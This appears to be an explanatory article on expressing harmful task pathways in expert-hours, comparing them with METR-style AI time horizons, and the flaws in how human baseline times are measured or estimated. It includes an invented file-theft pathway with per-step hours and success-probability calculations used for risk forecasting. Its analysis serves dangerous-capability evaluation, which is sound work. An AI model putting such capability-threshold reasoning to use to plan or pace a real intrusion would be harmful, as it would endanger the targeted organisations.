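# Expressing Harmful Tasks in Human Expert Time

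## What it means to state a harmful task in expert-hours

Evaluators often rate an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need to do them. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this rating in March 2025. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled programmer two hours.

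Stating a harmful task in expert-hours means measuring it by the working time a skilled person would need to complete it, the same unit used for a model's time horizon. A harmful pathway is the sequence of steps an actor takes from intending a specified harm to achieving it, for instance from deciding to steal a company's files to having them. Someone who knew that this pathway took 40 expert-hours could compare that figure with a model's horizon and hope to estimate how close the model is to completing the whole pathway.

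### The curve behind the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the metric. For that paper, METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and compared the times with the success of AI models on the same tasks. METR still uses this method with a larger set. According to its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear success criterion that a program can check. Most of the human times come from baselines, which are recorded attempts by paid professionals. METR then runs each AI agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools) six times on every task and fits a curve to the results.

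The research group Epoch AI republishes the estimates, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. Write t for the human time and p for the probability that the model succeeds. The regression then has the form ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − k ln t, and if h stands for e^(a/k), it rearranges to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half for any k. That makes h the 50% horizon. The other parameter, k, is the steepness. The larger k is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.

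The 80% horizon has to be shorter than h. For p to reach 0.8, (t/h)^k must equal 0.25, because 1/1.25 = 0.8. For a model with h = 8 hours and k = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of 8 hours, or 2 hours. With a steeper curve, k = 2, it would be 4 hours.

Real curves can be shallower than either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents working on the company's own research had success rates of 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Putting the geometric midpoint of each band through the formula gives a k of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Two points always fit a two-parameter curve perfectly, so this is only an illustration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticizes the METR chart, also gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, but it first adjusts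 upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so the match is partly luck. The drop from hours at 50% to minutes at 80% is not due to luck, and it matters for any harmful pathway that would fail if a single step went wrong.

METR puts limited weight on the 80% figure. In a clarification for METR nine months later, one of the 2025 paper's main authors pointed out that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. Measuring 99% horizons is not feasible, because the same author estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

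The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. In a harmful pathway, a 25-minute step may be hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 5-minute step.

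The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry therefore gains a lot on tasks with mixed results but little on those where the agent always fails.

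### Difficulty, and how long the machine runs

The hours in a two-hour horizon are human hours and measure a task's difficulty, though people often take them to mean how long an AI system can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR does not publish agents' running times, which vary with the provider and the set-up.

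A harmful task that takes an expert 40 hours of work could take an AI system an afternoon, or weeks if the task involves waiting that skill can't shorten. Expert-hours don't include this waiting time.

### Where measured horizons stand

Three models show the recent climb. GPT-5, added to METR's page in August 2025, had the horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes mentioned above. Claude Opus 4.5, added that December, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that last estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but says she does not take the specific number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR also enlarged its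 task suite and corrected an error in its analysis over this period, so the older and newer values are not strictly comparable.

As of early September 2026, the last model METR had added to the page was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on May 8. Naam gives that model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR also posted a notice on May 8 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the longest horizons now exceed what the suite can measure.

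METR has since turned to harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of November 20, and conclude that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

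### From a harm to a verdict

The reasoning that connects such figures to danger has five links. Here it is with a deliberately vague example, in which the hours are invented:

1. Name a harm: the theft of confidential files from a mid-sized company.
2. List the steps: study the target, get into its network, reach the files, copy them out.
3. Assign each step an expert time: 10, 18, 8 and 4 hours.
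4. Combine the times: by simple addition, 40 expert-hours.
5. Compare the total with a model's horizon: 40 hours against, say, the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6.

Every link carries an assumption, and they are not equally safe.

Naming the harm assumes that it has a definite end and a definite actor. "A cyberattack" might take an evening or a year, depending on how much damage counts and what the actor already has at the start. Someone with a stolen password, for example, has fewer steps left to complete.

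Listing the steps assumes that the analyst has found the route an attacker would choose, and that an AI system would take the same one. Errors in these assumptions mostly make the harm look more demanding than it is, because the analyst may overlook a shortcut. If a complete route takes 40 hours, the shortest route takes 40 hours or less.

Task times in expert-hours are hard to interpret because they depend on who counts as an expert. METR advises thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker. A specialist working for an attacker may resemble either. For much hazardous work, nobody is allowed to run the trial that would settle the question, so the hours have to be estimated indirectly.

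Four steps totalling 40 hours do not necessarily make a 40-hour task. By METR's definition, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits into independent pieces. Steps that depend heavily on one another can add up to the same number of hours, but they are much harder for a machine to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the 2025 paper, observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge needed for any single step.

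The comparison at the end assumes that a curve fitted mainly to software tasks holds for the harm in question. That is at least arguable for a network intrusion, but much more doubtful for laboratory work, because horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. In the formula, the probability of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model may still complete tasks beyond its horizon. With k = 1 and h = 12 hours, a 40-hour task has a success probability of 23%, which few people would call safe. At the two ends of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 12% and 62%. Whether this model could carry out the imaginary theft therefore ranges from "probably not" to "more likely than not", even without counting any uncertainty in the 40-hour estimate.

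### Why people want the conversion anyway

The first advantage of expert-hours is that anyone can understand them. A legislator can grasp "a week of an expert's work" far more easily than a benchmark score of 62%. Cotra calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Naam thinks the charts are badly misleading about real work, but grants that METR's was for years among the clearest ways to convey AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, also critical, cites the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark.

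Stating a pathway's length in expert-hours also makes it possible to estimate when models will reach it, because their time horizons have grown exponentially. METR puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, while Newsroom America repeats a figure of four months. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes about 1.7 doublings, which is seven months at the faster rate and ten to twelve at the slower one. This is probably the best argument for using expert-hours, because even a rough estimate is useful to a planner if an error of a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling, or about half a year.

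Much larger errors are possible, however. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google, as the real research tasks that agents complete with 80% success. Each gap is five doublings or slightly more, or between 20 months and three years of growth, and he argues that the real-work figure is also growing more slowly than the benchmark trend. His evidence comes from AI research inside two companies, and it is unknown whether an intrusion or a laboratory protocol would show a gap of that size.

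Horizon data also establish the trend across models better than any particular model's horizon, which is what a comparison with a 40-hour pathway requires. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 12 hours into 5 or 28. The METR author quoted earlier likewise considers the slope of the trend, and the date it implies for month-long tasks, more important results of the paper than any particular model's horizon.

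Because t and h enter the formula only as a ratio, the probability doesn't change if METR's human times and the pathway estimate are both twice as long as a true expert's. The errors cancel like this only if the two sets of hours come from similar people working under similar conditions. Most of METR's hours come from paid people with no background in the project. If the pathway's hours come from a veteran's guess about familiar work, the ratio can be off by a large factor even if both figures were produced in good faith.

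## How human completion times are measured

METR measures how long a task takes a person by paying people to do it and timing them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for METR's original suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection by David Rein and colleagues at METR, and last from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and last eight hours each. The remaining 66 are single actions that take a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR's own employees timed those. METR hired outside contractors for the longer tasks, which matter more for harmful pathways.

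### The baseliners and their working conditions

The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. According to METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated recruitment notice, people without formal credentials could also qualify by doing well on a paid trial task lasting 15 minutes to eight hours. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than these contractors.

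Baseliners get the same instructions as the AI agents and work in the same software environment. On HCAST tasks, they may search the internet but may not use language models, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. The clock stops during breaks, and METR expects baseliners to work quickly the rest of the time.

Baseliners know their field but nothing about the particular task, so their completion times include the time they spend getting oriented. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Even on tasks that need little background, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of general knowledge, such as how to forward a network port. A "10-minute task" may therefore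 contain as little as two and a half minutes of the work it is meant to measure. Insiders avoid much of this. On a handful of issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

Pay affects the times too. The recruitment notice offered $100 an hour plus two bonuses, both of which grew with the average time baseliners took to finish the task. Everyone who succeeded got $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest person got another $100 for each hour. If the average was four hours, someone who succeeded in four hours would earn $600, or $150 an hour, and the fastest person would get $400 more. Someone who failed would normally earn only the $100 an hour, so once success looked unlikely, it made sense to drop the task and start an easier one. METR also paid for no more than eight hours on any task, so few people had a reason to go on longer.

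In RE-Bench, by contrast, every participant has eight hours to get the highest score possible and may use AI tools. METR rates each of these tasks at eight hours and uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI agents. The task length is therefore fixed in advance rather than measured, and the human baselines determine only the score needed to pass.

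### From several attempts to one figure

Each HCAST task has a target score. METR discards attempts that missed it or broke the rules, and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, it is the cube root of 24, or about 2.9 hours.

METR chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, with a few people taking far longer than everyone else. An ordinary average would give those people a lot of weight and, according to METR, make the task times about 25% longer. The geometric mean also predicts AI success better.

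The original paper uses more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix gives a different denominator, reporting 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone (62%). RE-Bench attempts may account for the difference of roughly 100, since their participants had no pass mark, but Kwa and colleagues do not reconcile the two counts. On either count, METR set aside a large share of the attempts, between about 174 and 272.

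Nguyen and Fithian put the number of attempts per task at about four in the current suite of 228 tasks, and some of those attempts fail. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's "true" length. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces their spread on the logarithmic scale by the square root of the number of attempts, so four successes would bring the factor down to about 1.6.

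That calculation covers only random differences between people who succeeded. METR estimated the true length from the successful attempts, so it could not detect an error they all share.

### What failed attempts would add

Leaving out failed attempts creates this kind of error. If someone stops after eight hours without succeeding, their attempt is censored, meaning we know that eight hours were not enough but not how long the task would have taken them.

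Suppose five people try a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. METR's method excludes the two who gave up and gives a completion time of 2.9 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier method includes people who did not finish in the calculation. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a study early. It tracks the share of people who have not yet finished. At 2 hours, one of the five people finishes, leaving 4/5. At 3 hours, one of the remaining four finishes, leaving 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. At 4 hours, one of the remaining three finishes, leaving 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5. The share first drops below one half at 4 hours, so the median completion time is 4 hours.

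An exponential model also assumes that a person still working is equally likely to finish in any given hour. The completion rate is the number of successes divided by the total hours worked, including hours worked by people who failed, which gives 3 / (2 + 3 + 4 + 8 + 8) = 0.12 per hour. The median is then ln 2 / 0.12, or 5.8 hours, twice METR's figure.

The assumption of a constant rate is crude, because few people solve a four-hour problem in the first ten minutes. A log-normal model fits METR's data better. With METR's estimated spread for single attempts (a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural-log units), the maximum-likelihood estimate of the median from these five results is 5.3 hours.

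The effect of the failures depends on when people gave up. The last column below shows the result if the same two people give up after half an hour instead of eight hours.

| Method | Two give up after 8 hours | Two give up after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 4.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Exponential model, median | 5.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
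| Log-normal model, median | 5.3 hours | 2.9 hours |

METR used only successful attempts for two reasons. First, measuring how the chance of success rises with time on each task would be more expensive because it would take many more attempts. Second, many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI system. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. METR's pay scheme, designed to produce successful baselines, also encouraged people to guess quickly or leave early for tasks where they expected to earn more.

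This is a good defence in the case of people who left early. In the last column, the log-normal model agrees with METR's method to within a few minutes, because an attempt abandoned after half an hour gives almost no information about how long a three-hour task takes. The defence is weaker for people who worked until the money ran out, because whatever made them stop, they had spent eight hours on the task without solving it.

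An expert-hour should exclude people who are not experts, and METR admits that it matched people to tasks imperfectly. But if failing a task is the evidence that someone lacked expertise, the definition is circular, and the measured time is that of whoever managed to do the task within the limit.

The forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* uses a thought experiment to show how much information METR can lose by averaging only successful times. In it, one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every length in each range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times look the same for both tasks, with a geometric mean of about 4 hours. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. Only the success rate distinguishes the two tasks, at 78% for the first and 7% for the second, and METR's method doesn't use it.

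METR acknowledges that its method underestimates how long tasks take, especially longer ones, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. It later clarified that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. In the example with two eight-hour failures, the alternative conventions make the estimate 1.4 to 2 times as long. As of March 2026, METR had not yet included failed attempts in its model.

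If tasks take people longer than METR's figures, models can do longer tasks than their horizons suggest, so this error would understate the danger. If METR's times were half of what they should be, the 12-hour horizon that gave a 23% chance at the imaginary 40-hour theft would really be 24 hours, and the chance would be 38%.

Noise in the time estimates causes an error in the other direction, which offsets some of this. The longest estimates in a set are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, but METR considers this result very uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Nobody has put both corrections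 into one model, so it is unclear which is larger.

### The human horizon

METR has success rates for people as well as for AI agents, so it can calculate a horizon for its own baseliners. That horizon was about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on each task. Kwa and colleagues call the result artificially low because so many failures seemed to come from the incentives.

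The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reanalyses the same data and gives the human horizon as 98 minutes, with a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks. In the formula for p(t), these figures imply a steepness of about 0.55. The curve gives the baseliners a 30% chance on eight-hour tasks and an 80% horizon of only about eight minutes. Skilled professionals are unlikely to fail one in five eight-minute tasks for lack of ability. A badly fitting curve may explain part of this, but the figure supports METR's view that the human success rates reflect more than skill.

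The same post argues for using those success rates anyway, because the baseliners themselves fell well short of METR's fixed 50% threshold on long tasks. It instead defines a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than the baseliners. On this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because its success rate falls almost as slowly with task length as the baseliners' does, so the two curves cross only at an extreme length.

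The post warns against taking that number seriously. In its sensitivity test, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes if better-motivated people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. A comparison with human reliability is therefore useless until someone collects baselines from people who have good reason to persist. METR's method avoids this instability by ignoring the failures, but this introduces the bias already described.

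### Where measured times run out

The human times have the weakest support for long tasks, which matter most for long harmful pathways. The original suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 tasks of eight hours or more (43%). When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of 31 such tasks (16%). Across the whole suite, the share of tasks without a usable measurement has also grown, from 21 of 169 (12%) in the original paper to the 29% that Nguyen and Fithian report for the current suite.

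Even the five long tasks with human times may not have measured times in the ordinary sense. They may be the enlarged suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which all have a fixed rating of eight hours. METR's announcement doesn't identify the five long tasks, so the matching number could be a coincidence, but the pay limit makes the link plausible. If almost everyone stops by eight hours, the successful attempts at a task can hardly average more than that.

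For the other long tasks, someone at METR estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert. The estimates are based partly on similar tasks and on trial runs that did not follow the strict baseline rules. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, which makes them somewhat less accurate than a single timed attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon falls within the range of these long tasks, and none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours.

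No baseliner ever completed the HCAST contributor's task, so METR's main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited and managed. Both earned more if that figure was higher, because from February 2024 METR's call for tasks, *Bounty*, set the base price of an accepted task at three times the estimated cost of getting a human to complete it. The contributor says both people were honest but distrusts the arrangement. The resulting figures also look odd, since METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

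To see how much this mattered, the contributor reran METR's analysis without any of the estimated tasks. The trend barely changed and still reached month-long tasks before 2030. METR may have adjusted its estimates well. Or most of the estimated tasks may have been so difficult that every model failed them, in which case their exact lengths had almost no effect on the curves. The contributor warned that this second explanation would stop applying as models improved, and it largely has, now that the best models complete many of the long tasks. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has raised a related worry that a systematic error in the long estimates could distort how much progress appeared to accelerate in 2025.

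In comments on the post, METR's researchers mostly addressed a second test, in which the contributor kept only the 32 HCAST tasks that METR had never made public, in case models had seen the others in training. This delayed the projected date for month-long tasks to 2039. The researchers answered that the filter also removed the very short tasks, without which the oldest models have no measurable horizon. By their calculation, it made the uncertainty in the trend about seven times as large. When the contributor put the short tasks back, the date returned to 2030.

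One of the researchers wrote that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive, and that it had already spent over $150,000 on baselining. The researcher wished that every task had a baseline, but expected METR to move to a different framework for arguing that AI systems are safe before that happened.

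## Estimating times for work that nobody may be asked to perform

Measuring a human baseline requires someone to complete the task, and completing a harmful task causes harm. METR can pay contractors a bonus for solving a programming problem quickly, but paying one for breaking into a hospital's network would reward a crime and expose patients to a risk they never agreed to. Most countries outlaw intrusion without the owner's permission, and an international treaty bans the development of biological weapons. Other trials might be legal but still wrong. For example, timing novices on the hardest steps of a pathway would also teach them how to do those steps.

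People who have done such work know how long it took, but intelligence services and criminals have obvious reasons to keep quiet, and victims often do too. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, note that most companies don't want to share their security incidents, often for fear of economic damage. Even a researcher who obtained the hours might withhold them, because readers could check the figure only if the researcher also disclosed which steps it covers.

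Analysts therefore rely on substitutes. They can time people on harmless tasks, ask experts or a language model for estimates, search records of past cases, or infer times from what AI systems can already do.

### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in task requires the same skills as a harmful task without the harm. The target might be the researchers' own deliberately vulnerable server, or a capture-the-flag puzzle, where the solver has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. People attempt the stand-in under ordinary baseline conditions, and their times are as reliable as any other measured times. It is doubtful, however, how well those times predict how long the real task would take.

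Timing a stand-in task can underestimate or overestimate how long the real task would take. Someone working on a stand-in knows that a solution exists, faces no one trying to catch them and loses nothing by failing, so the real task may well take longer. But a hard contest puzzle can take longer than the break-in it represents, because organisers look for puzzles that slow down good players, while an attacker can look for the weakest of many targets.

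Harmless tasks in dangerous fields often have no human times either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, lists CVE-Bench, which tests the exploitation of known software flaws, and ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory protocols, among the benchmarks that still needed human baselines. Collecting baselines for either is legal, but someone has to find and pay the experts.

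METR's results on harmless tasks suggest that quantities that are easier to look up can be poor substitutes for timing the work. On 3,000 questions about videos, METR compared a model's success with the length of the footage needed for the answer. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that length, and the confidence interval included zero. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant correlation with the price of the job, which surprised METR. The black-market price of an exploit and the number of files an intruder stole may be equally poor measures of how difficult the work is.

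### Asking experts

An expert can estimate the hours a task would take, as a single number or a range, from a description of the task and the attacker. Security evaluators have made similar judgements for decades under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. They rate the "attack potential" an attacker would need to defeat a product. In version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual, this rating is the sum of points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access and equipment.

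An attack scores 0 points for time if it takes up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 7 for up to two months, 13 for up to four months and 19 for more than six. It scores 0 points for expertise if it takes a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts with different specialities. The points are added, so an attack that takes an expert a week scores 7, the same as one that takes a layman two months. This implies that the expert works about eight times as fast as the layman. But an attack that takes an expert two months scores 13, the same as one that takes a layman four months, which implies that the expert works only twice as fast.

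The scheme requires evaluators to state who is doing the work, which a number of expert-hours alone doesn't specify. But the total score can't be converted back into hours, because a long attack with simple means can score the same as a short one with rare equipment. The time the scheme counts is elapsed time, which may include waiting.

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, collected estimates closer to expert-hours. They asked experts how much effort a penetration tester, someone hired to look for security weaknesses, would need to find an unknown vulnerability in a software product. The experts considered 16 types of project, each with a different combination of four security measures. They estimated that two weeks of testing would be enough for a 50% chance of finding a severe vulnerability in every type, and none of the measures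 made a large difference to their estimates.

With 40-hour weeks, that is at most 80 expert-hours for a 50% chance of success. The time means little without the chance attached. If a tester is equally likely to find something in any given hour, a project with a 50% chance of success after two weeks has a 29% chance after one week and takes 6.6 weeks to reach 90%. These figures cover only the work of finding a flaw, not of using it.

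Sommestad and colleagues combined the experts' answers using Roger Cooke's classical method. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the researchers already know. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of what they think possible. Over many questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value about 5% of the time, and above the high value about as often. Experts who achieve this with narrow ranges get the most weight, and badly calibrated ones may get none. For hazardous work, it is difficult to find test questions that have known answers and are close enough to the real subject.

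Recruitment is another weak point. Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad (2013) studied how much effort a professional tester needs to find one common kind of flaw in a company's web application in *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*. A year earlier, Holm's message to a penetration testers' mailing list, *A survey on web application security* (2012), invited everyone to answer a survey on the same question for a chance to win a $100 gift certificate. An open invitation reaches many practitioners, but the respondents select themselves, and the prize rewards them for finishing the survey whether or not their answers are good.

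### How good the experts were when someone checked

Holm and colleagues compared expert estimates with real attacks on a legal target. At Baltic Cyber Shield, an exercise, a team of 16 attackers tried to break into networks defended by six other teams. Beforehand, 15 participants estimated the probability that an attack on a server would succeed under eight sets of conditions. The exercise reproduced only one set, in which the attacker has a working exploit for a severe vulnerability and a user's access to the service, and the server lacks a particular memory protection. A model fitted to the participants' answers predicted that 80.5% of attacks would succeed, but 56 of the 169 attacks in the exercise did (33.1%).

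All 15 experts overestimated the attackers, with estimates from 50% to 99%. They were also more confident about this scenario than about any of the other seven, rating their certainty at 3.6 out of 5 on average.

Holm and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The attackers may not have had a user's access to every service, though this doesn't explain the whole gap, since the experts' average for the same scenario without access was still 52%. More seriously, some respondents may have understood an "attack" as a series of attempts. The attackers compromised every type of server at least once, so on that reading the right answer was 100% and the experts' estimates were too low. The same ambiguity affects estimates of how long a break-in takes, which may cover one attempt or all the work up to the first success.

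The exercise tested estimates of the probability of success, which also affects how long an attack takes. If attempts are independent and equally long, an attacker needs three attempts on average at the actual success rate of 33.1%, compared with 1.24 at the experts' estimate of 80.5%. A duration based on the experts' estimate would have been too short by a factor of 2.4. The error could be much larger for individual servers, because success rates ranged from 7 out of 9 attempts to 1 out of 18.

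Credentials were a poor guide to accuracy. The expert with the closest estimate, 50%, had 13 years of professional experience and a self-rated competence of 3 out of 5, and many others looked better on these measures. This supports scoring experts on test questions, as Cooke's method does. Holm and colleagues recommend such scoring but lacked the data to try it.

Direct tests of duration estimates are easier to find for ordinary work. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. METR's staff expect most of their own estimates for software tasks to be within a factor of 4. Experts on hazardous work are unlikely to do better, because they rarely learn whether their estimates were right. An error that large would mean the 40-hour theft imagined earlier could take from 10 to 160 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of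 1 would then have between a 7% and 55% chance of success.

### Records of past cases

Estimators don't have to guess how long a task takes if they have a record of attackers' actual work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by the US research organisation RAND, uses data on real vulnerabilities that had no public fix and the exploits written for them, and briefly discusses the labour time needed to write an exploit. RAND offers the data as a supplement to the usual proxy examples and expert opinion.

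Such data come from people doing the work in earnest, but a collection of exploits contains only finished ones. It leaves out projects abandoned after three months, so the times have the same bias as baselines that exclude failed attempts. The collection's owner also decides which researchers see it.

Records of attacks rarely include the hours they took. Even counting the attacks can take a lot of reconstruction, as the Tallinn exercise shows. Sensors in the defenders' networks produced about 3 million alarms, of which roughly 100,000 came from the attackers' machines and 19,000 matched attempts to run code on a target. Holm and colleagues merged alarms that concerned the same attacker, machine and service within 30 seconds of each other, which left the 169 attacks. A different cut-off would have produced a different number of attacks, and so a different success rate.

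The researchers couldn't tell from the traffic which attacks had succeeded, so they relied on the attackers' screenshots and observers' notes. Even then, they sometimes couldn't tell which service the attackers had exploited. These gaps remained despite consenting attackers and complete network recordings. After a real break-in, an investigator sees only the activity that reached the victim's systems, and would miss days of preparation on the attacker's own computer.

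### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate thousands of durations in an afternoon without anyone doing the work. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate task times for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues that people had sorted into time categories from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions.

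Each prompt contained a task description, some background and reference times for easy and hard examples. The prompt for software issues also included an instruction to lean towards higher estimates when unsure, because engineers usually guess too low. The estimates still bunched together, which made long issues hard to tell apart. On Cybench, both models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

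It may be unfair to say that the models overestimated. They had to estimate how long an experienced person working alone would need, but Cybench records first-solve times, which come from the fastest of many competing teams. A correct estimate would usually be longer than the recorded time, so the comparison cannot separate the models' error from this difference in definition.

Errors in a reference time also carry over to every estimate based on it. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) used AI assistance to estimate the times for one of his sets of hacking tasks, and used Cybench's first-solve times as his main reference for other challenges. A reader objected that these were the times of the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

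*WeirdML Time Horizons* builds a time horizon for machine learning tasks from model estimates alone. The logistic curves look good, but the author advises treating them with great caution because nobody knows how long any of these tasks takes a person. The 95% confidence bands on the charts come from resampling the data, which can't reveal an error that all the estimates share.

### BRIDGE: human time from AI success

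Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Mila institute in Quebec, used the model estimates only as a comparison for a method of their own. BRIDGE infers how long a task takes people from the record of which AI models succeed at it. The method borrows item response theory, which examiners use to work out how hard a question is and how able each student is from the same set of answers. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is

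P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50% chance.

Ability and difficulty have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To turn difficulty into time, BRIDGE uses METR's original 170 tasks, for which human times exist, and fits a straight line:

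ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. A task one unit harder than a one-hour task should therefore take about 2 hours 16 minutes, and one three units harder about 11.5 hours. The line can be used to estimate the human time for any new task of known difficulty, so nobody has to be timed performing it.

Liu and colleagues fitted the task difficulties to pass-or-fail results on METR's tasks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, machine learning competitions and a collection of tasks from 44 occupations. They had results for 51% of the possible model-task pairs.

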